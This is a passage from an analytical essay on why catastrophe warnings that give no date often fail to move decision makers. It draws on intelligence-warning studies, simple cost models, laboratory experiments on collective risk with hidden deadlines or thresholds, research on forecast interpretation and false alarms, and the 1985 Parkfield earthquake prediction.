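# Why catastrophe warnings without a date often fail to move decision makers

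## What a warning says about time and why it matters to a decision maker

Experts and officials issue catastrophe warnings so that governments, firms and households can act before the event. Seismologists warn about faults, epidemiologists about new viruses, and economists about debt. They can often describe what would happen and roughly how bad it would be, but they can say when much less often. Here, a warning is dated if it gives a day, a year or a bounded period in which to expect the event, and undated if it conveys only that the event is likely or possible.

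Many undated warnings have led to little or no action. One explanation is that people who believe a disaster is coming, but don't know when, keep putting off preparations. This explanation needs testing. It may well be wrong, or right only for some kinds of measure, because decision makers ignore warnings for many reasons unrelated to timing.

### Five ways to state the time

Warnings differ in timing specificity, that is, in how narrowly they say when the event will happen. The usual forms are these:

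- An exact date. Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, an article for American intelligence analysts, recounts how Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, kept telling the Dutch military attaché in Berlin which day Hitler had chosen for his attack in the west. The last of these days, 10 May 1940, was the real one.
- A time window, meaning the period to which a stated probability applies. The US Geological Survey (USGS) puts the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area at 72% over 30 years.
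- A probability per year. The engineers' "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year, this one included.
- A trigger: an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a set response. A town might resolve to close its floodgates whenever the river gauge reads five metres.
- Nothing at all. The intelligence scholar Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, quotes the US Director of National Intelligence, who testified in January 2019 that the world would "remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic".

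These forms overlap more than the list suggests. A 72% chance over 30 years is equivalent to roughly 4% a year if the risk is constant. The definitions above awkwardly count only the first as dated, and a minister with four years in office may not notice any difference between them.

A trigger needs no date, but it works only if people have agreed beforehand what counts as meeting it. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, describes a similar idea called "transition warning", in which analysts watch one specific threat so that officials can decide when to carry out the plan for it. The difficulty is in wording the condition. Military planners sometimes speak of acting on "unambiguous warning", but a plan with that condition has no trigger yet because, as *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* points out, any judgment of whether a warning is ambiguous is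 subjective.

Seismologists also distinguish predictions from forecasts. According to USGS, a prediction must specify an earthquake's date and time, location and magnitude, and no scientist has ever successfully predicted a major earthquake. A forecast gives the probability of a range of possible earthquakes in an area over some period. The location and magnitude in a prediction matter as much as the date. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* gives the example of predicting an earthquake "tomorrow at 7:45 AM", which will almost certainly come true somewhere in the world but is useless. It also dismisses the statement that a very active fault will eventually produce a large earthquake, which is true but gives a planner almost no basis for a decision.

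### Dahl's argument about strategic and tactical warning

An early version of the thesis comes from the study of surprise attacks. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), compared failures such as Pearl Harbor with successes such as the Battle of Midway and found that general, long-range warnings, called strategic warnings, usually existed but rarely led to action. Successes depended on precise, tactical intelligence and on leaders who were willing to listen, a quality he calls receptivity. The more common explanation for the failures is that analysts did not "connect the dots" among the warnings that investigators nearly always find afterwards. Dahl's reasoning is partly about attention. In the testimony that mentioned pandemics, the Director of National Intelligence also warned about cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change, and Dahl doubts that leaders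 can use such a list to decide where to act.

Dahl's main statistical evidence, in *The Plots that Failed* (2011), is a collection of 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. He found that most of the plots the authorities broke up failed because police or intelligence officers had obtained very precise information about particular people, often from informants or members of the public. He acknowledges that the main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only failed plots, so he cannot tell whether the same kinds of tips and informants were also present before attacks that succeeded.

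A second and bigger problem for the thesis about dates is that a precise warning need not be precise about time. Davis (2003), a longtime CIA analyst, defines tactical warning as a search for information about the incident, the perpetrator, the target, the timing and the method, so timing is only one of five items. It hardly figures in the three foiled cases that Dahl described in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008). For 15 months the FBI watched the men who planned to attack Fort Dix, and it acted on an event more than a date, arresting them when they tried to buy rifles. The "Lackawanna Six", who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp, were not actively plotting any attack when the police arrested them. Dahl's evidence therefore supports a claim about specificity in general, but only weakly supports one about dates.

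The kind of official who receives a warning also matters. In a review of Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Sculerati objects that Dahl does not distinguish between military commanders, who are used to acting on incomplete information, and law enforcement officials, who need a case that will stand up in court and tend to set vague reports aside. Some officials who seem to want more specific warnings may be looking for admissible evidence.

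Later cases have mostly supported Dahl's view. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviewed a book of 16 case studies and found none that contradicted him. But one of them, the planned sale of the company Bergen AS to a firm with Russian connections, shows that a strategic warning can help. A general warning about hostile business acquisitions led to a legal framework that officials later used to act on a specific warning. Precise warnings also fail when decision makers aren't receptive to them. In the Journal of Intelligence Research and Studies' *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (2024), Dahl says that Israeli leaders seem to have disregarded tactical warnings in the days before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

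Grabo, writing in the early 1970s, would have told officials to stop asking for the date. In her experience, analysts can judge fairly well whether an enemy is preparing to attack, less well whether the preparations are complete, and worst of all when the attack will come. She cites a study of 162 operations with a set day, of which about 44% started late and 5% early. An agent who reports the enemy's plan perfectly will therefore give the wrong day almost half the time. Hitler is said to have postponed the western offensive 29 times, and each postponement made the date in Oster's warnings wrong. When Oster gave a week's notice of the real attack, the Dutch did not even put their forces on alert.

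All of this concerns officials, mostly in defence and intelligence, who face an enemy that can change the date if they discover it. Predicting an earthquake does not change when it happens.

### When waiting pays and when it does not

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant 3% a year, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is 0.97 to the power *n*. The chance that the event has happened is therefore 3% after one year, about 11% after a four-year term of office and about 60% after 30 years.

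Suppose the event would cost $1,000 billion, and a one-off measure such as a sea wall costs $10 billion and would halve the loss. Delaying the wall for a year saves $0.4 billion in interest at 4%, but leaves a 3% chance of losing the $500 billion the wall would have saved, an expected loss of $15 billion. A decision maker can work out without a date that waiting is the worse choice unless the hazard rate is below about 0.08% a year, or one chance in 1,250.

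But 97 times in 100, the year passes without a catastrophe, and the official who waited is $0.4 billion better off. If the hazard rate is constant, the risk is the same the next year, so waiting is just as attractive as before.

Suppose instead that everybody knows the event will come at the end of year ten, and that the wall takes two years to build. Those two years are the lead time, which is how long a protective measure takes to put in place. A wall finished in year three protects against nothing for seven years. If the government waits until the end of year eight to start, the cost in today's money falls from $10 billion to about $7.3 billion and the risk does not rise, provided that the date holds and the builders finish on time. A sensible government would start somewhat earlier in case of building delays. After the end of year eight, every month of delay is dangerous. Ikani (2025),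 in *Beyond the Binary*, describes the same limit in intelligence work: after a critical point even an accurate warning loses its value, because mobilising takes time. By the time the last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, effective action may no longer have been possible.

If decision makers only compare costs, knowing the date of a catastrophe can justify delay, while not knowing it is a reason to start now. So if undated warnings often fail to prompt projects such as sea walls, either people depart from this calculation, which experiments can test, or officials are making a different calculation from the public's.

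The answer changes for measures that nobody can keep up for long. Suppose an evacuation or a full military alert costs $1 billion a week and, again, halves the loss. At 3% a year, the chance of the event in any one week is below 0.06%, so a week of alert is worth about $0.3 billion, less than it costs. If a credible warning puts a 10% chance on next week, the same alert is worth $50 billion. Knowing the timing is therefore valuable for these measures, and an official who declines to take them on an undated warning is acting reasonably. Many of the responses to attack that Dahl and Grabo discuss, such as alerts and deployments, are temporary in this way. Davis is considering lasting measures when he compares national defence to that of a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still fit good locks, outdoor lights and an alarm.

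A decision maker can usually do something short of building a sea wall. *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action* (Scolobig, Potter and colleagues, 2022) recommends cheap "no regrets" steps while confidence in a warning is low, because they either reduce the need for later action or prepare for more disruptive steps. In the sea wall example, such steps shorten the lead time.

### Why undated warnings are hard to score

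If a warning gives a date and the date passes quietly, everyone can see that the warner was wrong, and over several such warnings a decision maker learns whom to believe. An undated warning provides much less evidence. For example, a minister might think it equally likely that the danger is imaginary and that it is real, with a 3% chance of striking each year. After four quiet years, a whole term of office, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) lowers the minister's credence in the danger only from 50% to 47%, so the minister has learned almost nothing about the danger or the expert who warned of it. After 30 quiet years, the credence is still 29%.

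Undated warnings are also harder to act on because careful scientists and cranks can sound alike. The Conversation's *Nobody can predict earthquakes, but we can forecast them. Here's how* notes that unscientific earthquake "predictions" are often of the "sooner or later" kind. Successful warnings are also hard to recognize. Ikani repeats an old observation that most of them look like false alarms, because they leave enough time to avert the threat.

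Readers can lose trust in a warning even when it is right. In October 1969 American analysts began to forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos, without saying when. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks and then dropped it. Grabo says they did so because readers had begun to question it when no offensive came, although nobody had decided it was wrong. The analysts renewed the forecast in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

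A false alarm is a warning whose period passes without the event, so strictly speaking an undated warning can never become one. But officials supply a period of their own, such as their term of office. Suppose an official who builds the wall is embarrassed if the term ends without a disaster (a false alarm), and one who does not build it is embarrassed more if the disaster comes (a miss). At 3% a year, the chance of no disaster during the term is about 89% and the chance of a disaster about 11%, so the official does better by waiting unless a miss would hurt about eight times as much as a false alarm. For the public, a miss is fifty times as bad ($500 billion against $10 billion). An official whose career would suffer only five times as much from a miss will rationally wait, and the public will be worse off. The model is crude, but Davis reports that policy officials do remember warnings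 that came to nothing and worry about spending on defences that turn out to be "unnecessary".

### Rival explanations

When a warning has no date, other factors are often present that could also stop people from acting, so a case supports the thesis only if we can separate the effect of the missing date from the effects of those factors.

Apart from the missing date, the most obvious reason decision makers fail to act on a warning is that acting has drawbacks of its own. Davis concludes from the public record that intelligence agencies gave a strategic warning about al-Qaeda before 11 September 2001, and that policy officials received and believed it but did not take protective measures on the scale of the threat. Some observers blame an unwillingness to accept the political and economic consequences. Israeli leaders also had a warning in 1973, but Ikani notes that they hesitated to mobilise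 because it would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria towards war. If such drawbacks are the real obstacle, we would expect measures with few of them to go ahead without a date, and measures with serious ones to stall even with a date.

Unclear instructions may also explain why these warnings fail, though the best evidence is about the public. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reviews decades of research and lists five things that make a public warning more likely to produce timely action: guidance on what to do, the time, the location, the hazard with its consequences, and the source. The time tells people when to start protecting themselves and when they should have finished. But a warning without a time often lacks guidance too, which makes it hard to tell which omission made it fail. Officials can also find warnings unclear. Scolobig and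 colleagues report that when Argentina's weather service gave a group of decision makers the same text and asked each to draw the warned area on a map, the maps were very different.

Even a warning with a time window can fail if decision makers do not trust its source. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American agencies identified the likely invasion and a timing window, but the policy response did not match the urgency of the warning, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*. The French and German governments remained unconvinced that Russia would invade at all. Ikani traces much of their doubt to the American intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier and to the surprise at Kabul's fall in 2021.

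Officials may get little credit from voters for preventing a disaster, and a missing date gives them a convenient excuse if they fail to prevent one. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, some American policy officials complained that nobody had warned them more specifically. Many people blamed intelligence collection, which Grabo judged to have been outstanding. By the beginning of that month, the agencies had already reported that Soviet forces were in a high state of readiness to invade. Such complaints are poor evidence that warnings fail because they lack a date, since an official who would have ignored a dated warning has every reason to say afterwards that he needed a date.

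## Experiments on how people act when the timing is uncertain

To test whether a missing date makes people wait, contrary to the sea wall calculation, an experimenter can hide a deadline from some people, show it to others and keep everything else the same. Few researchers have done this. Most of the relevant experiments vary something related to timing, such as the amount of protection needed or the wording of a forecast. Nearly all of them study students or other members of the public, so they are only indirect evidence about officials.

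### A group game with a hidden deadline

Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test, reported in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*. They adapted a game in which a group has to raise money to prevent a disaster, but each member would rather the others paid.

Six players start with 40 units of experimental money each. In every round, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund holds at least 120 units when the game ends, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, there is a 90% chance that all six lose the rest of their money. The target is half of the group's starting money, so a fair share is 20 units each.

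The participants were 246 people in Brussels, most of them students. Twelve groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. Another 14 groups knew only that it would last ten rounds on average. From the end of round 8, a virtual die gave their game a one-in-three chance of stopping after each round. For the last 15 groups, the die rolls began at the end of round 6, with a one-in-five chance of stopping each time, which is a constant hazard rate of 20% a round.

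| What players knew about the end | Groups | Groups that reached the target | Players in successful groups who gave exactly the fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes after round 10 | 12 | 8 (67%) | 44% |
| One-in-three chance after each round from round 8 | 14 | 9 (64%) | 31% |
| One-in-five chance after each round from round 6 | 15 | 7 (47%) | 19% |

The groups that knew the deadline gave about 12 units a round, the slowest steady pace that would reach the target, and the successful ones reached it only in the last round. The groups with a hidden deadline gave more in the first five rounds, and they gave most when the deadline was most uncertain. The successful ones had usually reached the target by about round 8. This is the opposite of what the thesis predicts, since the groups that knew the deadline finished later.

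Giving earlier did not make the groups more successful, though. The success rate fell from 67% to 47% as uncertainty grew, but the drop was not statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report a chi-square test with a p-value of 0.50, which means that differences at least this large would occur about half the time even if uncertainty about the deadline had no effect. But the experiment was too small to show that uncertain timing is harmless to success. By a standard calculation, it would take about 90 groups in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size.

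Some of the failures may have been bad luck. To be safe if the game stopped after round 6, a group had to raise 20 of a possible 24 units each round, and groups in the most uncertain version gave less than that. Based on the paper's counts of groups still playing in each round, eight of the 15 games stopped after round 6 or 7, when five or six would be expected. The average game in this version lasted about eight and a half rounds instead of ten. These groups had less time than the others, so their lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean they were less willing to pay.

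The researchers think players hesitated to give even more at the start because they could not be sure that the others would do the same. The behaviour of the successful groups fits this explanation. When the deadline was hidden, their members gave more after the others had given more, and less after the others had held back. Successful groups with a known deadline showed no significant pattern like this. As uncertainty grew, more players also gave either more or less than their fair share.

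Two features of the game make it an imperfect model of an undated warning. The players knew the exact odds, while a minister who hears that a pandemic is "likely" knows much less. A unit also cost the same in round 1 as in round 10, so players gained nothing by waiting except the chance to see what the others did. They might have given later if delay had saved them money, as it does for a government that postpones a sea wall.

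Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, so the finding that people act earlier when they don't know the deadline is based on 41 groups. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), a theoretical study of whether groups gain from paying for information about the target, still cites the experiment among earlier work on uncertainty in such games.

### When people do not know how much is enough

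Uncertainty about how much effort is needed has had a much worse effect in the laboratory, and researchers have tested it far more often. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

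Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that a computerised spinning wheel would pick the number after they had contributed, with every value between 100 and 200 equally likely. Neither case involved uncertainty about time.

Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 15 each. A player who buys 14 instead of 15 saves €0.95 (the price of an expensive chip, less the €0.05 it would have paid back) but loses €15. If the number needed could instead be anything from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 paid back. It is worth €2 to the group because all ten members benefit, so each player would prefer that someone else buy it.

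The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When they knew the number of chips needed, they avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games. In 10 of those 20 games, they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, which made no significant difference. When they did not know the number of chips needed, disaster was certain in 16 of 20 games and at least 80% likely in the other four. The players had discussed targets and made pledges beforehand. Groups that did not know the number proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 166 chips on average, but then bought fewer than 80.

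Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much the uncertainty had to shrink before people cooperated. In their model, if the other players buy their share of the chips needed for complete safety, it is worthwhile for each player to do the same only if the range of chips that might be needed is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, which is 15 divided by 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Groups should therefore reach safety when the range is 145 to 155, which is 10 chips wide, and fail when it is 140 to 160, which is 20 chips wide.

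In the experiment, eight of ten groups succeeded when they knew the exact number. When the range was 145 to 155, four of ten made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. No group escaped when the range was 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. The results for the known number and for the range of 100 to 200 match those from 2012 so closely that they may come from the same groups, so it would be unwise to count them twice. Nobody has tested whether something similar holds for dates, but if it does, a forecaster could narrow a time window from 30 years to 20 without changing anyone's behaviour.

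*On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) allows a closer comparison with the hidden-deadline game because it used almost the same rules: six players, €40 each, contributions of 0, 2 or 4 per round, and a target of €120. All the groups knew that there were ten rounds, but some did not know the target, which could be anything from €0 to €240 in steps of €20. The ten groups that knew the target all reached it, giving €121 on average. Groups that knew only the odds of each possible target gave €101. A third set of groups did not know the odds either, because a participant in another room had set them without knowing what they were for. These groups gave €83.

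Part of this apparent decline in cooperation is sensible behaviour. When all the possible targets are equally likely, a group maximises its expected earnings by giving €100, so an average of €101 is close to ideal. The further fall to €83 is not statistically robust once the analysis controls for what the groups proposed and gave at the start. According to the short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some other experiments find that unknown odds make matters worse than known odds do, while others find no significant effect.

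Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the main result when they ran the game with known and unknown targets among 240 people at an Australian university. Nine of ten groups that knew the target gave at least $120, compared with three of ten that did not know it. Halfway through the game, the experimenters unexpectedly announced a narrower range for the target to some other groups. A range of $108 to $132 led to significantly higher contributions in the second half than in groups that received no such news. A range of $84 to $156 had no significant effect.

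In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up with 750 people, uncertainty about the target did not always reduce contributions. Groups of five players with 40 tokens each gave about as much when the target was somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens as when it was exactly 100. Uncertainty reduced their contributions only when the target averaged 150 tokens, three-quarters of everything they had. Each version had 25 groups, more than twice as many as in the earlier experiments, so the result deserves some weight. Perhaps people can tolerate not knowing how much is enough as long as the likely amount is modest.

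An unknown target amount does more damage than an unknown deadline, probably because a group with a hidden deadline still knows how much it has to contribute. It can protect itself against an early end by reaching the target early, and every contribution brings it closer. A group with an unknown target can't tell when it has contributed enough, and no single contribution is likely to decide the outcome.

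Many undated warnings also leave out how much preparation would be enough. An epidemiologist who cannot say when the next pandemic will come usually cannot say how many hospital beds it will require, either. If a government then does too little, these experiments point more towards the missing amount than the missing date as the reason, although the date is the more obvious explanation.

### How people read a time window

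All of these players knew the rules of their game, and the experimenters checked that they understood them. People who read a real forecast have no such help, and they often misunderstand the timing it gives.

If the hazard rate is constant, the next earthquake is slightly more likely to come in the first year of a ten-year forecast than in any later year, because it can come in a later year only if the years before it were quiet. Yet people who see a ten-year forecast tend to think the earthquake is less likely today than in year ten.

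Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) began to study how people judge timing in forecasts of a few days in *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, which surveyed scientists and non-scientists. In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, the same group found that people expect an eruption late in the forecast window even when the window is shorter than a week. Changing "in the next" to "within the next" did not remove this bias. Scientists' answers did not differ significantly from non-scientists', which matters because scientists advise governments.

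The group then tried to correct the bias. Earthquakes in the Cook Strait had shaken Wellington in 2013. In *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020) asked people how likely they thought an aftershock was at different times. Some forecasts included an extra statement about the near future, to draw the reader's attention there. This reduced the bias in a forecast covering 24 hours to one week, but did not remove it in a forecast covering seven days to one year.

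The mistake is particularly bad for aftershocks, which are most frequent right after the main earthquake and become rarer with time. People who expect the danger towards the end of the week are expecting it when the risk is lowest.

These findings raise a problem for the idea that warnings need dates. An official might add a time window to a warning to make it more urgent, but some readers would take the end of the window as the date and so have a reason to wait, like the players who knew that their game had ten rounds. However, Doyle and colleagues measured how likely people thought the event was, and a person can underestimate today's risk and still buy bottled water, so we don't know how much preparation the bias prevents.

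The length of the period over which a risk is stated also affects how people respond. A flood with a 1% chance of arriving each year has a 26% chance of arriving at least once in 30 years. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) found that people who read about the flood risk over 30 years saw more danger than people who read about the risk over one year. *Broad bracketing for low probability events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested choices with money at stake. In six experiments, showing people the cumulative probability over a longer period made them more willing to protect themselves, and the effect persisted when they made repeated decisions and saw the result each time.

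So a 30-year window makes a disaster look more probable and may also make it look further away. For a lasting measure such as flood insurance, the higher probability seems to matter more than the apparent distance, but it might matter less for a measure that people must take this week. Governments that publish 30-year probabilities, as Japan's does for earthquakes, are relying on the higher probability, though none of these experiments tested the two effects against each other.

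### Imminence, false alarms and trust

If people discount a danger that seems far off, they should respond more to a warning as the event approaches. Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues tested this with real storms in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (2020). In the winter of 2018–19, users of a Swiss weather app received wind warnings with a link to a short survey. About 2,600 people gave usable answers, and 1,426 of them said the storm affected their safety or their daily routine.

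People who read the warning during the storm reported the strongest response, and people who read it more than six hours ahead reported the weakest. The researchers also randomly assigned some users a longer warning that described the likely damage, but it made no difference to what people did. The researchers concluded that fear of something imminent drives behaviour more than information does.

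The finding about timing is weaker than it looks. The researchers assigned the wording at random but not the timing, which depended on when a person opened the message. People who check a weather app in the middle of a storm may differ from those who check it at breakfast. The scale also favoured people who read the message late. It gave one point for planning nothing, two or three for planning to act, and four or five for having already acted, so somebody who learned in the morning about an evening storm could have a good plan and still score only three. Even with this advantage for late readers, lead time (the notice people had before the storm) accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

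In experiments on preparing for severe weather, *Discounting under Severe Weather Threat* (Cox, Webster and Losee, 2022) found that a storm's timing significantly affected evacuation decisions only when the storm was a month or more away. The probability that the storm would hit them affected both whether people evacuated and how they used their resources. The pattern followed a hyperbolic curve, which means that the value people put on a future event falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For evacuation, at least, this suggests that a warning loses little force if the forecaster is unsure of the date by a few days, but that people are harder to persuade if the storm could come this month or next year.

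How a forecast expresses probability can also affect people's decisions. When Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate an imaginary town near a volcano, fewer chose to evacuate if the forecast stated the chance in words than if it used numbers. A warning that an eruption is "likely soon" is vague about both the time and the chance, so an experiment that replaced it with "70% within ten days" could not show which change had helped.

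A dated warning can also be a false alarm, and people may stop listening after too many of them. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this in the laboratory. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated cost much more if they froze. Participants received advice from a decision aid, and the experimenters varied how often it recommended salt on nights when the temperature stayed above freezing.

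Very high false alarm rates led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice. That would suggest giving the probability that an event will happen within a given period, instead of promising that it will come.

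Outside the laboratory, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different records of false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, other things being equal. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. These are observational data, so places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, but the effect is large enough to take seriously. The effect also comes from repeated warnings, which communities in tornado country get every year, while most people will hear very few warnings of a great earthquake or a pandemic in their lives.

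British forecasters sometimes issue warnings of storms that are unlikely but would be severe. According to *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response to severe weather* (Taylor, 2023), people who do not realise that such a storm is unlikely may trust the forecasters less when it does not come.

A warner could avoid this by admitting the uncertainty, but many experts worry that doing so will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They found that disclosing uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. Giving a numerical range had little negative effect on trust.

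Howe and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, found that Americans who read a prediction of sea-level rise with a best and a worst case trusted the scientists more than those who read only the most likely figure. The gain disappeared when the message added that storm surges are unpredictable, so nobody could quantify the full effects.

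Both studies are about uncertain quantities, such as unemployment or the height of the sea, and neither tested whether people accept that an expert does not know when something will happen. If the results carry over, an expert who says "probably between five and 40 years from now" would lose little trust and might gain some. "It will happen, but nobody can say when" is closer to the version of Howe's message that did not increase trust. Even that version did not reduce trust in the scientists compared with giving a single figure, so it is hard to blame the failure of undated warnings on a collapse of trust.

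### Students and governments

The participants in these games were mostly students playing for small sums. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, they earned €15.20 on average. The mean age in Brussels was 24. The experiments did not reproduce the stakes for a finance minister who must find $10 billion for flood defences, or the minister's experience of negotiation. It isn't obvious whether ministers would find cooperation easier or harder than the students did. They can sign binding agreements and punish countries that do not pay, which should make cooperation easier, but they also have voters who would prefer lower taxes, which may make it harder.

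One advantage of the games over real cases is that they remove most rival explanations. The players believed the warning because it was part of the rules. They knew what to do and could do it by pressing a key. Under these conditions, hiding the deadline did not make people wait. If officials do wait after an undated warning, the delay probably comes from the missing date combined with something the game left out, such as doubt about the expert or a measure that is expensive and unpopular.

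The game also left out lead time, since money counted as soon as a player gave it. An experiment could easily add a delay, for example by making each contribution count only three rounds later, and test whether players with a hidden deadline give even earlier or give up.

A term of office would be harder to reproduce. In the hidden-deadline game, all the players stayed until the die ended it, and they lost their own money if the fund was short. A minister, however, will probably have left office before the disaster comes. To imitate that, an experimenter would have to let players leave with their money after a few rounds and replace them with strangers.

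## Earthquake predictions with dates at Parkfield and New Madrid

No government would withhold the date of an earthquake from some residents as an experiment, the way a researcher can withhold a deadline from some players of a game. The closest substitute is to study what people did when they were given a date. The United States had two well-publicised cases within six years. In 1985 government scientists predicted an earthquake at Parkfield, a ranching settlement of about 34 people in central California. In 1990 a business consultant predicted one on a specific day near New Madrid, a small town in Missouri. Neither earthquake happened when predicted. Most of the evidence is about households, but at Parkfield researchers also followed fire departments, schools and county emergency offices through a three-day alert.

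### How scientists arrived at a date

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years average about 22, and 22 years after 1966 is 1988.

A physical argument supported the arithmetic. North-west of Parkfield, the two sides of the San Andreas fault constantly creep past each other, which strains the locked stretch at Parkfield at a nearly steady rate. USGS scientists William Bakun and Al Lindh assumed that the same patch of the fault breaks each time and releases the same amount of stress. Such "characteristic" earthquakes would recur regularly, like a bucket that tips over each time a dripping tap fills it.

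The 1934 earthquake didn't fit the pattern because it came only 12 years after the one in 1922. The forecasters' model allowed the Parkfield section of the fault to break early, before the stress reached its usual limit, so they could leave 1934 out when they calculated the next date. Without it, the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 counted as two gaps of 22. The series then looked remarkably even, and the resulting forecast was narrow, with a 95% chance of an earthquake by the end of 1992.

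Including the 1934 earthquake in the Parkfield series makes the prediction much less precise. The five gaps between earthquakes then have a standard deviation of about seven years. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the chance of an earthquake by the end of 1992, given that none had happened by April 1985, was only about 60%.

The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), a panel of scientists that advises the USGS, endorsed Bakun and Lindh's forecast, the first it had approved. On 5 April 1985 the director of the USGS announced that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 was likely before 1993 and that a magnitude 7 was possible. The public announcement put the chance at 90%, according to the USGS. Some accounts give 95% instead, which was the confidence level of the forecast itself, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein,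 1993).

### What households in three towns did

In the spring of 1988, California's Office of Emergency Services posted a brochure to more than 122,000 households in seven counties, covering the whole area that a magnitude 7 earthquake might affect. The brochure predicted an earthquake by 1993, with a 90% chance that it would be magnitude 6 and a 10% chance that it would be magnitude 7. It told readers that officials might be able to give a 72-hour warning, and listed about 20 ways to prepare and six ways to limit the damage. It reached San Luis Obispo County two days before the date when, according to newspapers, Nostradamus had predicted a great earthquake. About 100 people rang the county office to ask whether a large earthquake was really coming.

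For *Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1990), Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar surveyed random samples of households in three towns in 1989. They picked Coalinga because an earthquake had devastated it in 1983, Paso Robles because it was equally close to Parkfield but had no such experience, and Taft because it was far from Parkfield and lacked that experience too.

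| | Coalinga | Paso Robles | Taft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Parkfield | 25 miles | 25 miles | 75 miles |
| Households that returned the questionnaire | 52% | 40% | 31% |
| Had heard of the prediction | 94% | 89% | 65% |
| Recalled that the earthquake would come by 1993 | 45% | 40% | 23% |
| Rearranged household items to make them safer | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Bought earthquake insurance | 20% | 10% | 11% |
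| Made the house more earthquake-resistant | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| Cancelled or delayed large purchases or investments | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Formed a neighbourhood emergency group | 3% | 1% | 1% |

It is unclear how many people prepared. According to the study's summary, about half did in each town. But in the chapter with the detailed results, "about half" refers to people who looked for more information on how to prepare, and no single practical step was taken by more than 31% of respondents in any town. The shares among all residents were probably lower than those in the table, since people who cared about earthquakes were more likely to return the form.

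Respondents mostly chose quick steps. Between a fifth and just over a quarter stockpiled emergency supplies, and up to 31% found out what to do during an earthquake. Far fewer bolted the house to its foundations or did similar work. Mileti and colleagues call this the path of least resistance. They found that residents were also less likely to remember the advice to anchor the house than the advice to move heavy objects off high shelves.

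But leaving the house alone may have been reasonable. The magnitude 6 earthquake, which had a 90% chance, would probably have broken some windows and chimneys in Parkfield and done slight damage in the nearest towns. The magnitude 7 that could have wrecked weak buildings 40 miles away had only a 10% chance.

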